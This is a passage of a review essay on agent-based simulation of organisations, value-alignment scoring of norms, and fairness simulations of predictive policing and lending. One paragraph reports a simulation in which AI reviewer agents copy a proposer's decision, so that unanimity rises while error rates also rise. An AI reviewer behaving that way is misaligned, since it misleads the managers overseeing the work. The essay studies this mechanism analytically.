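The design concepts are a checklist of eleven topics: basic principles, emergence, adaptation, objectives, learning, prediction, sensing, interaction, stochasticity, collectives and observation. *Describing human decisions in agent-based models* (Müller, Bohn and colleagues, 2013) extended the protocol to cover human decision-making, because the original was designed mainly for ecological models.

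Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, admit that many descriptions still lack the detail needed to rebuild a model. They think this is mainly because modellers describe the story they have in mind, which is always simpler than the program. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does".

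*VISA* (He, 2026) reviews attempts to replicate published models and reports that descriptions often omit the order in which agents act. The week of five flags shows how much can depend on that order. The paper proposes replacing prose descriptions with eight linked tables and nineteen rules that a computer can check. He used such tables to rebuild two published models in a different programming language. He described a third, industrial model in the same way but could not reproduce it, because it needed proprietary software and data that were unavailable.

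### Ways of representing people who adapt

The hand-written rules in the illustration are easy to understand and change, but Tilbury's review cites complaints that modellers often choose such rules ad hoc. Unlike full rationality, partial rationality can take many forms, and a modeller who picks one may build the result into the model.

A regression on the agency's records can replace the guess. The records might show how often caseworkers with different experience and workloads overrode an earlier score. Osoba, Vardavas and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Focused Agent-Based Modeling Using RL Behavioral Models*, point out that a regression assumes past patterns will persist and that the records capture what causes people's decisions. An agency most needs a forecast when it is about to introduce something new, and both assumptions are weakest then.

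Cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar are general computer models of how people reason. A modeller could use one to give a simulated caseworker her own memory of past flags and have her recall the most vivid ones. Osoba and colleagues object that this is more detail than a policy analyst needs. Several mental processes can lead to the same decisions, so it may never be possible to tell from data on decisions which one is right.

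They favour reinforcement learning, in which the modeller specifies what an agent can observe, what it can do and what counts as a reward. The agent then learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The modeller doesn't need to describe how the agent thinks, and the agent can adapt to situations that past records don't cover.

Since then, researchers have started using language models to play the people. The modeller describes a caseworker and her day in words, and the language model produces her decision. Whether language models can stand in for people is an empirical question, and the method takes a lot of computation. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) simulated a billion agents by using a small neural network, which needs less computation, in place of the language model, and repeated the simulation with five sets of random draws.

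### Reinforcement learning in the minority game

Osoba and colleagues tested their approach on two existing models. One was the minority game, which generalises a puzzle about a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than half of the people go. In each round, every player chooses 0 or 1, and the less popular choice wins. Everyone then learns which choice won, but not by how much.

Of the 301 players, 300 followed a standard hand-written rule. Each of these 300 had two randomly drawn strategies, each of which gave a choice for every possible combination of the last two winners. In each round, the player used whichever strategy would have won more often so far. The remaining player was a neural network that took the last three winners as input and learned from its wins and losses.

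The 300 ordinary players produced a fixed cycle of winners: 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Any three consecutive winners determine the next. For example, 1, 1, 1 always leads to 0. The learner learned this pattern and won every round. Osoba and colleagues repeated the training ten times, each time with a different set of opponents, and the learner came to play perfectly against each set.

A trained learner no longer always won when tested on 100 newly drawn populations. The new populations also followed predictable cycles, but the labels could be swapped, giving 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. A learner that had memorised the first cycle would choose wrongly in half the rounds of the second.

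Training against a new population each time did not solve the problem, because remembering three winners is not enough to tell which cycle is under way. Osoba and colleagues state that the learner needs to remember six. Five would not be enough, because both cycles contain the sequence 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, but the next winner is 0 in one cycle and 1 in the other. Osoba and colleagues report a training run as confirmation, although its caption gives the learner's memory as five.

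This failure is serious in a model of an organisation, because a modeller may train simulated caseworkers in the agency as it is and then change a rule to study the effect. If the caseworkers have only memorised how to act in the old agency, their response to the change is weak evidence of how people would respond. Retraining them after the change avoids this problem, but it shows how they might eventually behave, not how they would behave in the first months.

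The researchers also put three learners in a group of ten players. The learners improved with training, but comparisons with the standard rule were inconclusive. To stabilise the training, the researchers gave the three a shared critic, which real colleagues don't have. This program evaluated the learners' choices using information about all three.

### Reinforcement learning in an influenza model

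The second test used a model of flu vaccination with about ten thousand simulated people, connected in a network that represents Portland, Oregon. Each year they decide whether to get vaccinated, and flu then spreads through the network. Afterwards each person rates how useful vaccination was or would have been, on a scale from 0 to 1, based on their own experience and that of their contacts. The simplified version in the study updates a running total V from the latest rating Δ:

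V(new) = s · V(old) + Δ

Dividing V by its largest possible value gives the probability of getting vaccinated next year. s determines how long people remember. With s = 0.5, someone with three years of ratings has a 57% chance of getting vaccinated if they rated vaccination at 1 last year and 0 in the two years before. The chance falls to 14% if they rated it at 1 three years ago and 0 since.

Osoba and colleagues replaced one of these people with a learner whose reward was the number of seasons without flu. After 750 rounds of training, it avoided flu a couple of percentage points more often, on average over 100 seasons, than people following the standard rule. They also trained two groups of 40 learners. Those with few contacts seemed to improve more than those with many, but the researchers say they need more data to be sure. They found no sign that the learners had begun to act in step.

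These experiments show that the learners can pursue a reward, but not that they behave like people. The reward in the flu model does not penalise vaccination, so getting vaccinated every year is the best policy. The standard rule draws on surveys about how people decide, so a learner that outperforms it may behave less like the people surveyed. Testing for realism would require comparing the learner's choices with real vaccination decisions, but the study compares only how well agents avoid flu.

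Tilbury's review of reinforcement learning in economic models concludes that it may help with representing agents. However, it increases the computation that simulations need, and does not make their results easier to interpret or more consistent from run to run.

### What a reward leaves out about an organisation

Osoba and colleagues say their learners can represent real decision-making if the modeller knows what people value and can express it as a reward. This is difficult in an organisation, because staff have habits and professional duties and follow unwritten rules. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an AI agent that worked alongside several teams in a large technology company. They found breakdowns over the tacit rules of working together and over how far people should trust the agent. A modeller who asked the teams about their goals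 beforehand might not have learned of these rules.

A modeller can still represent some features of organisations explicitly. Incentives are the easiest to express as a reward. Suppose a caseworker wants to avoid blame. Ignoring a correct flag brings blame M, and following a false one brings blame F. She should follow the flags if

a · M > (1 − a) · F

If the two kinds of blame are equal, she follows any score that is right more than half the time. If missing fraud brings her four times as much blame, she follows any score that is right more than 20% of the time, even one that is right only 25% of the time. A manager can therefore change how staff use a score by changing how much blame each error brings, even if the score and everyone's opinion of it stay the same.

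Workload limits how many of an algorithm's flags people can follow, however much they trust it. A caseworker who gets 15 flags a day and has time for nine can follow at most 60% of them. In the illustration, a caseworker with plenty of time follows 56% of the flags from a score that is right 85% of the time, because false alarms have damaged her trust. The two rates look almost the same in a monthly report, but extra staff would help only the first caseworker. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) proposes using simulated agents to forecast how demanding people will find a task, which might eventually provide estimates for this part of a model.

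Turnover removes what people have learned. Based on average drift alone, a newcomer who starts at p = 0.5 must follow 40 flags to reach full reliance on a score that is right 85% of the time. If people leave after following 20, their p has reached only about 0.75, and reliance in the office never rises above that level.

Routines preserve some of this knowledge. In a 1991 model by the organisational theorist James March, employees learn from the organisation's code of shared beliefs, and the organisation updates the code to reflect employees whose beliefs are more accurate. March found that the organisation could learn more in the long run if new employees adopted the code slowly, because their differing views lasted long enough to improve it. *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (2024) solved a reduced version mathematically, and its results agreed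 well with simulations. Such a check can catch programming errors before the modeller adds features that make an exact solution impossible.

### Recent models of mixed human and AI organisations

In *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) propose "dynamic employee agents", language models that imitate individual employees. Each agent would be based on a consenting employee's personnel records, psychological questionnaires and calendar data. A company could then try several ways of introducing an AI tool on the same simulated workforce. They say they have developed and validated such a platform, but the article presents only the design. They also warn that a model built from volunteers may misrepresent other employees, since people who trust management may be more likely to take part.

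Other researchers solve their models mathematically. In *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025), a manager pays workers to make an effort, and each worker can see whether the previous one did. The manager may replace a worker with an AI system. Because the system is just as productive as the worker and costs the same, the model isolates the effects of replacement on incentives and on how workers monitor each other.

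Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, specifies a model and runs part of it. The specification covers who does the work, what each person or AI agent can see, who may change the procedures, and what evidence the organisation keeps. To show why workload matters, Wang describes a team that can draft four pieces of software a day, review five and integrate nine. Doubling the drafting capacity with AI raises output only from four to five, because reviewers become the bottleneck. Raising review capacity to eight as well brings output to eight. These figures come from a calculation, as the simulations leave out queues and capacity.

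In Wang's first simulation, an organisation repeatedly chooses between three ways of arranging its work, based on samples of their error rates. Midway through some of the runs, the arrangement that was worst overall becomes the best. The results for one fixed method of sampling are:

| Evidence the organisation keeps | Value per task, stable conditions | Value per task, conditions change midway |
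|---|---|---|
| Current round only | 0.452 | 0.583 |
| All rounds | 0.480 | 0.480 |

Keeping all the evidence helps while conditions are stable, but after the change, old evidence makes the organisation slow to abandon an arrangement that used to be best. Keeping the last eight rounds plus the current one gave 0.576 over the whole run and the highest value of the three in the final eight rounds.

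In the second simulation, AI agents review each other's work. One agent proposes a decision and three others vote on it, and each is right 90% of the time on its own. If the reviewers never copy the proposer, the majority is wrong in 3.5% of cases. If they copy it 80% of the time, the majority is wrong in 9.6% of cases, while unanimous agreement rises from 69% to 91%. A manager who took agreement as a sign of quality would conclude that the reviews had improved. Wang chose all the costs and error rates for both simulations, so they show how these mechanisms could work but don't measure the size of the effects in any real organisation.

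Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, simulated 8,000 tasks under seven ways of organising AI agents, and also recorded real language-model agents at work. Arrangements that imitated human teams often did worse when they added handovers that lost information, while those in which the agents shared a lasting record of the task did better. Liu argues that AI agents lack the motivation, identity and trust that hold human organisations together, and depend instead on their prompts, memory and permissions. On this view, a modeller should use different rules for the AI agents and the staff in a mixed organisation. For example, a caseworker's trust in the score carries over from one day to the next, but an AI agent's behaviour may depend on which of yesterday's records its prompt includes.

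## How value alignment is measured inside a simulation

Each run of an agent-based model produces numbers, such as how many claims the simulated agency investigated and how many people it wrongly accused. To judge these numbers, the modeller has to define a value such as fairness using quantities the model records. Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Bellaterra, near Barcelona, have developed several ways to do this. They score norms, meaning rules that an authority sets, such as a tax rate or a duty to review every accusation.

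### Values as preferences between states

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, describe the world as a set of states, with actions that move it from one state to another. A value is a person's preference between states. Prf_v(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 for how much that person prefers the new state s′ to the old state s as far as value v is concerned. A norm changes which moves are possible or where they lead. Its alignment with the value is the average preference per move over all the paths it allows:

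Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf_v over every move on every path) / (total number of moves)

Suppose the welfare agency can be in three states, with few, some or many wrongful accusations. A claimants' representative gives +0.5 to a move from some to few and −0.6 to the move back. She gives −0.8 to a move from some to many but only +0.4 to the move back, because it does not undo the harm. Staying in the same state counts as 0.

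The agency starts with some wrongful accusations, and that level can change in two steps. In the first step, the agency moves to either fewer or many wrongful accusations. In the second, it either stays at that new level or returns to the starting one. The norm is an independent review of every accusation. It prevents the move from some wrongful accusations to many, so the agency stays at some.

| Path without review | Sum | Path with review | Sum |
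|---|---|---|---|
| some → few → few | 0.5 | some → few → few | 0.5 |
| some → few → some | −0.1 | some → few → some | −0.1 |
| some → many → many | −0.8 | some → some → few | 0.5 |
| some → many → some | −0.4 | some → some → some | 0 |
| Average over eight moves | −0.10 | Average over eight moves | 0.11 |

The difference of 0.21 is the relative alignment of the review norm compared with no review.

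Two options at every step give more than a billion paths after thirty steps, so Sierra and colleagues suggest randomly sampling paths of a fixed length. They also treat all moves as equally likely, which they admit is unrealistic. If the agency with the review moved from "some" to "few" only one time in ten, the norm's alignment would fall from 0.11 to 0.03.

The researchers tested the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 9 and the other player nothing. The norms were no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. They sampled 20,000 paths of ten games each.

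When one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random, the progressive tax was best for anyone who only wanted the players' totals to be close. The flat tax and no tax tied, because taking a third of each player's winnings leaves the ratio of their totals unchanged. Under two definitions that mixed equality with personal gain, the taxes differed only when the other player always defected. For a player who cared only about her own winnings, no tax was always best or tied for best.

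This kind of ranking can hide the fact that every norm does harm. If one player always defects and the other chooses at random, the payoffs imply that after ten games the gap between their totals averages 73% of the larger total without tax and 56% with the progressive tax. The players started with equal totals, so both norms have negative alignment with equality.

### The tax society

In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) score only the final state of each run. A function f_v rates that state from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly for it), and the alignment of a set of norms is the average rating over many runs. By this measure, an agency whose wrongful accusations fell and then returned to their original level would score the same as one whose level never changed.

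Their example is a society of 200 agents whose starting wealth is random between 0 and 100. In each round, the agents pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5% and then goes back to them. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. The society ranks its members by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40, and four norms govern what happens:

- **Tax rates.** Each wealth group pays a fixed share of its wealth.
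- **Redistribution.** Each group receives a fixed share of the fund, divided equally among its members.
- **Detection.** The authority catches each evader with a fixed probability of at most 50%.
- **Fines.** A caught evader pays the tax and an additional fine.

Montes and Sierra take equality to mean a low Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. They take fairness to mean that evaders end up poor:

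f_equality = 1 − 2 · (Gini index)

f_fairness = 2 · (share of evaders in the poorest group) − 1

To combine the two, they multiply the scores, and make the product negative if both are negative.

A genetic algorithm searches for good values of the twelve parameters. It starts with 100 random sets of norms and estimates the alignment of each from 500 runs of ten rounds. It then draws pairs of sets, keeps the better of each pair as a parent, and blends the parents' numbers to produce the next generation. The five best sets survive unchanged. The search stops when a set scores above 0.9, after 50 generations without improvement, or after 500 generations in total.

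The searches found these norms, with groups listed from poorest to richest:

| Norms optimised for | Tax rates (%) | Shares of the fund (%) | Detection | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% |
| Product of the two | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% |
| Lower of the two | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% |

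The last row comes from a separate search that maximised whichever value had the lower alignment. Montes and Sierra call two values compatible to degree d under a set of norms if the alignment with each is at least d. The next table gives the scores, starting with a baseline in which nobody pays tax and nothing changes:

| Norms | Equality | Fairness | Product | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
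| Baseline | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 | −0.59 |
| Optimised for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| Optimised for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Optimised for the product | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Optimised for the lower value | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

An equality score of 0.95 means a Gini index of 0.025, and a fairness score of 0.93 means that 96.5% of evaders are in the poorest group. The search stops at 0.9, and both scores are above that, so better norms may exist.

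The norms optimised for equality raise the fairness score from −0.59, its value with no norms, to −0.28, although Montes and Sierra describe them as very neglectful of fairness. The improvement is easy to miss because the score is negative even for a society whose evaders are spread evenly over the five groups, which would score −0.6.

The agents in this society do not adapt. Evaders always evade and everyone else always pays, even at a tax rate of 79%. Montes and Sierra chose fixed behaviour to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on how agents reason. If high rates turned honest agents into evaders, the search would have to be run again with a rule for when agents switch.

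### Which norm gets the credit

The scores measure how well a set of norms works as a whole. To find each norm's contribution, Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. They add the norms to the baseline one at a time and record how much each one changes the alignment. A norm's Shapley value is the average change it makes across all possible orders, and four norms have 24 possible orders.

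Suppose that catching evaders raises the fairness score by 0.4 on its own, that fines alone do nothing because nobody gets caught, and that the two together raise it by 0.8. Catching adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. Fines add 0 if they come first and 0.4 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.2. The two values add up to the total gain of 0.8.

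Montes and Sierra report these Shapley values for the norms that their first three searches found:

| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fines | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sum | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| Gain over the baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

The last two rows should agree, but in the product column they differ by more than rounding can explain, so some of the figures there must be slightly off.

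Tax rates may still affect the alignment despite their zero in that column. Adding a norm to this set sometimes lowers the alignment, and a norm that raises it in some combinations and lowers it in others can average out at zero. Montes and Sierra checked every combination and found that only the norms optimised for equality never lower the alignment when added.

Tax rates get nearly all the credit for equality, and redistribution gets almost none. Montes and Sierra infer that the wealth gap shrinks as soon as taxes are collected. But taking a similar percentage from everyone hardly changes the Gini index, which depends on relative wealth. The gap shrinks when the tax fund is paid back in roughly equal shares. Redistribution gets almost no credit because the baseline already divides the fund equally, so switching to the optimised shares changes little.

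Other baselines were possible, because a baseline only has to leave the society as it started. With no taxes or fines the fund is empty, so any rule for dividing it would meet that requirement. If the baseline gave the whole fund to the richest group, collecting taxes would widen the gap until redistribution was corrected, and much of the improvement would be attributed to redistribution. A Shapley value therefore depends on the baseline, and the modeller should choose one that the institution might really adopt.

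### From scores to a diagnosis

These tools come close to the credit assignment that Osoba and colleagues asked for. At the welfare agency, a low alignment score would show that the simulated system violates a value, and Shapley values could estimate how much the weekly target, the override rule and the appeals procedure each contributed to the violation. Low compatibility would show that a set of rules promotes one value but undermines another. If even the best rules had low compatibility, the agency would have to choose between its values or change something the search did not cover.

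The diagnosis is only as good as the function used to measure the value. In the tax society, the fairness function does not account for honest agents. The poorest group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of its members are always honest. The norms optimised for fairness give that group 2% of the fund, which keeps both its evaders and its honest agents poor. The function also does not account for where the remaining evaders are. In the sample run that Montes and Sierra plot for the equality norms, most evaders become the richest people in the society.

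The equality function can also give misleading scores. The norms optimised for the lower of the two values score 0.74 on equality, although they split the society into a richer and a poorer class with a gap between them. When one score is negative, multiplying the two penalises improvement in the other. With fairness at −0.28, raising equality from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the product from −0.14 to −0.27, so a search that maximises the product would select the less equal society.

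Suppose the welfare agency measures fairness by the share of accusations that claimants overturn on appeal. It accuses 200 people, of whom 100 are innocent, and 40 of the innocent people appeal and win. The agency then introduces a fee for appeals, and only 10 appeal and win. The share falls from 20% to 5%, and a Shapley calculation would attribute an increase in fairness to the fee, even though the agency still accuses 100 innocent people. In a simulation, the modeller knows which claimants are innocent and can directly count how many of them are accused. An agency using the same function for live monitoring would rarely have that information.

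### Water policy as a test bed

Perello-Moragues and Noriega (2019), in *A Playground for the Value Alignment Problem*, propose simulated water policy as a shared test problem for value alignment, much as chess and robot football served earlier AI research. Policy separates two easily confused tasks, building values into the rules of a system and building them into the agents who live under those rules. They call a policy effective if it meets its declared objectives, and good if its outcome is good by the values of the people it affects. They describe the applications so far as modest. One studied how farmers adopt new technology under subsidies, and another studied how people press for changes in urban water policy.

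In *Using Agent-Based Simulation to understand the role of values in policy-making*, Perello-Moragues and Noriega used a small model to simulate 30 years of farmers irrigating from the same river. Productivist farmers care about money and about getting enough water. Environmentalist farmers care somewhat less about money and also want water left in the river. Farmers are either happy or unhappy, and unhappy ones change their behaviour. A productivist who is short of money may ignore the water limit, and one with enough money expands the farm if the policy allows it. Environmentalists always obey the limit, and unhappy ones who can afford it take only half the water they need.

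The modellers compared two policies in a population with equal numbers of each type. The first aimed at wealth, allowed 10,000 cubic metres of water per hectare a year and let farms expand. The second aimed at conservation, allowed 1,000 cubic metres and banned expansion. Under the first policy, farmers' average wealth rose faster, but the river repeatedly fell below the recommended flow.

A second experiment kept the first policy and varied the mix of farmers. As expected, happiness rose with the share of productivists, whose values the policy was built on. But even with only productivists and a generous water limit, some farmers stayed unhappy because they all expanded until the river could not supply them. A policy designed around one group's values can thus fail that group because of its members' combined choices. With only environmentalists, nearly half were happy under the same policy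 because they left much of the permitted water in the river.

These results follow from invented rules about what makes farmers happy. The model includes only farmers, so a town downstream could run short of water without lowering the acceptance score.

Noriega and Plaza (2022), in *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design*, set out a fuller procedure for household water use in a city. The designers turn each value into a measurable goal and set a satisfactory level for it, such as a 15% cut in domestic use over five years. They then judge a policy by how well it achieves the shared goals, by the side effects of its methods, and by how acceptable it is to households and other groups with values of their own. A policy that achieves the goals can still be unacceptable to these groups. Noriega and Plaza report no simulation results. Vidal Lamolla, Molinos Senante and colleagues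 apply a similar model in *Assessing urban water demand-side management policies before their implementation*, using four types of household to assess nudges and changes in water tariffs. They name the shortage of good data as an obstacle.

### Measuring conflict between agents

All these methods need someone to define what a good state is. Kierans et al. avoid this step in their 2025 paper *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* by measuring conflict within a population, which can include both people and AI agents. They calculate the probability that two randomly chosen members have incompatible goals in a given problem area, so the same population can have little conflict in one area and a lot in another.

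Take ten people at the welfare agency and the question of what to do with a flagged claim when the evidence is unclear. Six want to investigate, three want to close the claim, and one has no goal. If both draws are from the full ten, the probability of a conflict is

2 · (6/10) · (3/10) = 0.36

Nine are in favour of letting claimants appeal to an outsider, and one is against. The probability of disagreement is then 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18. Averaging the two areas would hide that the agency's disagreement is mainly about unclear evidence.

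Now suppose the agency adds ten AI agents, all copies of one program, whose goal is to investigate unclear claims. The population then has 16 members with the goal of investigating, three with the goal of closing and one without a goal, so the probability of conflict falls to 2 · (16/20) · (3/20) = 0.24. A modeller who counts every agent equally would report that alignment had improved, even though nobody at the agency has changed their mind.

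Low conflict can also coexist with bad outcomes. If all the staff want to accuse as many claimants as possible, the conflict measure is zero. It would detect a problem only if the simulated population included the claimants. Some conflict may also be useful, for instance between an investigator and the official who hears appeals. A modeller can use the measure to locate a disagreement, but needs an outcome measure to find out whether the disagreement does harm.

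### Norms and values that both change

So far the values have stayed fixed while the norms varied. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, consider systems in which both can change. They describe a system as in equilibrium when its norms fit its members' values, so that people can follow the norms and act on their values at the same time. New members, new technology or new laws can upset this balance. The organisation can then revise its norms, or its members can reconsider their values.

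One proposal is to measure misalignment with three indices. The first would record how far a person's actions satisfy both their own values and the norms. The second would combine these individual scores for a group while taking account of minorities, and the third would track whether misalignment is rising, falling or oscillating over time. On this view, compliance rates alone are insufficient because people may follow a rule out of fear.

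They also expect two tipping points. One comes when people's values have moved so far from a norm that the norm has to change, for example when many people stop following an outdated regulation. The other comes when a norm has become so familiar that it changes what people value. Agent-based models might show where these thresholds lie under different assumptions about sanctions and how information spreads.

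Ajmeri and colleagues distinguish how fast circumstances change, how fast organisations revise norms and people absorb them, and how fast people's values shift. If norms lag behind circumstances, people may stop trusting them. If norms change too quickly, people cannot coordinate because they do not know what to expect from one another.

The paper is a research agenda and reports no results, formulas for the indices, or estimates of either threshold. If an agency persuaded caseworkers that wrongful accusations matter less than they thought, an index that compares only norms and current values would show this as reduced misalignment. Ajmeri and colleagues want people to reflect on their values without losing their autonomy, and they accept that some disobedience may be desirable. An index would therefore have to distinguish a change of mind after reflection from one under pressure.

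### Outcomes or duties

Montes and Sierra judge a norm by its consequences, and contrast this with work by Serramia et al. on choosing norms that fit a society's moral values. In that work, the designer states in advance how strongly each norm supports each value, and an algorithm picks the set of mutually consistent norms that best supports those values. Montes and Sierra call this view implicitly deontological, meaning that it treats a norm's moral worth as a matter of duty or principle. They object that the designer assumes this support without further justification, and argue that only outcomes can show whether a norm promotes a value.

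In the tax society, norms with heavier punishment can score lower on fairness towards evaders, although a designer would probably say that heavier punishment supports this value. The norms with 45% detection and an 85% fine score 0.74 on fairness, while those with 31% detection and a 77% fine score 0.88, because taxes and redistribution also affect where evaders end up. A table that rates support for each norm separately would miss this interaction.

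Some norms seem to matter regardless of their results. For example, a claimant who never got a hearing has a complaint even if the agency decided her case correctly. A score for the simulation's final state does not reflect this unless the state includes a count of refused hearings. The modeller can add that count or restrict the search to norms that provide hearings, but both options require someone to decide before the run that hearings matter.

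Outcome-based scoring also relies on value judgements, which are built into the function that rates states. Its advantage is that it can reveal when a norm fails to deliver what its supporters expected. But if the modeller doubts that the simulated people respond as real ones would, a principle people have agreed on may be a better guide than the simulated consequences.

### Whose values count

In Montes and Sierra's approach, the designer defines each value. Sierra and colleagues start from individual preferences and then combine them across people and across values. The order in which they combine them makes no difference if every step is a simple average, but with other methods it can reverse the conclusion about alignment.

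Suppose a new rule changes the agency's state, and two people rate the change for security and for privacy:

| | Security | Privacy | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Second person | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.1 | |

A modeller might score a change by its effect on the value it serves worst. If she scores it for each person and then averages, the result is −0.3. If she averages the people first, the change scores 0.3 for security and 0.1 for privacy, so its overall score is the lower figure, 0.1. The second method gives a higher score because it lets one person's gain in privacy make up for the other's loss, even though each person loses something they value.

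When ratings are averaged, small gains for many people can outweigh large losses for a few. At the welfare agency, if 95 claimants rate a rule at 0.1 and five rate it at −1, the average is 0.045, so the rule counts as aligned. A modeller who also reported the lowest rating would see that the rule severely harms some claimants.

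## Simulations of policing, lending and recommendation

Some simulations model a single use of an algorithm, often starting from real records. The best-known examples concern policing, lending and recommendation, and date from 2016 to 2020. Creager (2019) observes that such papers tend to propose a model of one domain, show that some baseline policy becomes unfair in it over time, and then offer a fairer policy. A modeller who sets out to show a failure can usually find assumptions that produce one, so a result is more convincing if it still holds after other researchers change the assumptions.

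### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested a predictive policing algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. Police records contain only the crimes police know about, so they estimated the rest by combining a 2011 national survey of drug use with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

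The resulting map showed estimated drug use spread across the city, mostly in line with population density, but the drug arrests police recorded in 2010 clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These two largely non-white and low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm, which derives from earthquake models. For every day of 2011, it used past police records to predict the rate of drug crime in each square of a grid, and flagged the squares with the highest predictions for extra patrols. Black residents would have experienced this targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. The survey suggested that drug use was roughly equal across these groups.

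In the original run, nobody in the simulation reacted to the algorithm. Lum and Isaac next assumed that officers find 20% more crime in any flagged square, and fed the extra crimes back into the data. The gap between predictions for flagged squares and those for other squares then grew wider than it had in the original run. They do not report repeating the simulation.

The claim that patrols would be out of proportion to crime depends on the survey map, which applies national rates to one city and assumes that people use drugs near home. Lum defends this last assumption in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* by arguing that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. If people from all over Oakland came to West Oakland to use drugs, the police map would be closer to the truth than she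 assumes.

The feedback result does not depend on the survey, because the algorithm would distort even a perfect record of crime. It does depend on the assumption that patrols add 20% to the crime recorded in flagged squares. If patrols also prevented a fifth of the crime there, officers would record 0.8 × 1.2 = 96% of the original number, and the feedback would slightly favour squares without patrols.

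The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. Critics also objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime. Lum replied that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys measure it independently of the police, and that any reasonable algorithm would have made very similar predictions from the same records.

### Three forecasting rules in Baltimore

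A newer simulation casts doubt on that last claim. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers to places with many recent crimes. They simulated hot spots policing using density maps of crimes from either the past month or at least the past year.

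The simulation covers 300 days from January 2019 and uses Baltimore's crime records. Each day, the forecasting rule places 40 or 400 officers. If k officers are in a neighbourhood, they detect each crime there with probability 1 − 0.5^k, so one officer detects half the crimes and three detect 87.5%. In some settings, residents also report 40% of crimes. The rule uses the detected and reported crimes to place officers the next day. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which combined 40 or 400 officers, reports or no reports, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

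PredPol detected the largest share of crime on average in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest gap between the average police shares of Black and White neighbourhoods. But its patrols became more uneven across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer one. By the last day, the longer map was detecting the most crime in six settings. A city could therefore prefer one system after a short pilot and another after a year.

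When PredPol used records of aggravated assault, its patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used records of all crimes, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, although Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. The racial gap in patrols shrank only when patrols were moving away from the group that had started with more of them. Semsar and colleagues warn that the gap might have reopened in the other direction in a longer run.

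The Baltimore study assumes that police records contain every crime that happened, an assumption Lum and Isaac set out to challenge. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but the police have recorded 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other. If the first gets 55% of the patrols, the simulation counts it as under-policed, although it has only half the crime. The shift towards White neighbourhoods is therefore relative to recorded crime. The study also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime and uses the same reporting rate everywhere.

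Relying on residents' reports, the obvious remedy for feedback from patrols, can introduce a new distortion because reporting rates differ between districts. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar et al. in which the forecast used only crimes that victims reported. Districts where victims reported less got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate.

### A fair lending rule that lowers credit scores

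In lending, the decision changes the person as well as the data. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank that sets a cutoff on credit scores for each of two groups. A borrower who repays gains 75 points, one who defaults loses 150, and a rejected applicant's score stays the same. If a borrower repays with probability ρ, the expected change is

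75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

This is positive only if ρ is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank breaks even at ρ = 80%. A bank that only wants profit therefore lends only to borrowers whose scores will rise on average.

A fairness rule can push the bank past that point. Demographic parity requires it to lend to the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Under either rule, the bank chooses the most profitable cutoffs the rule allows.

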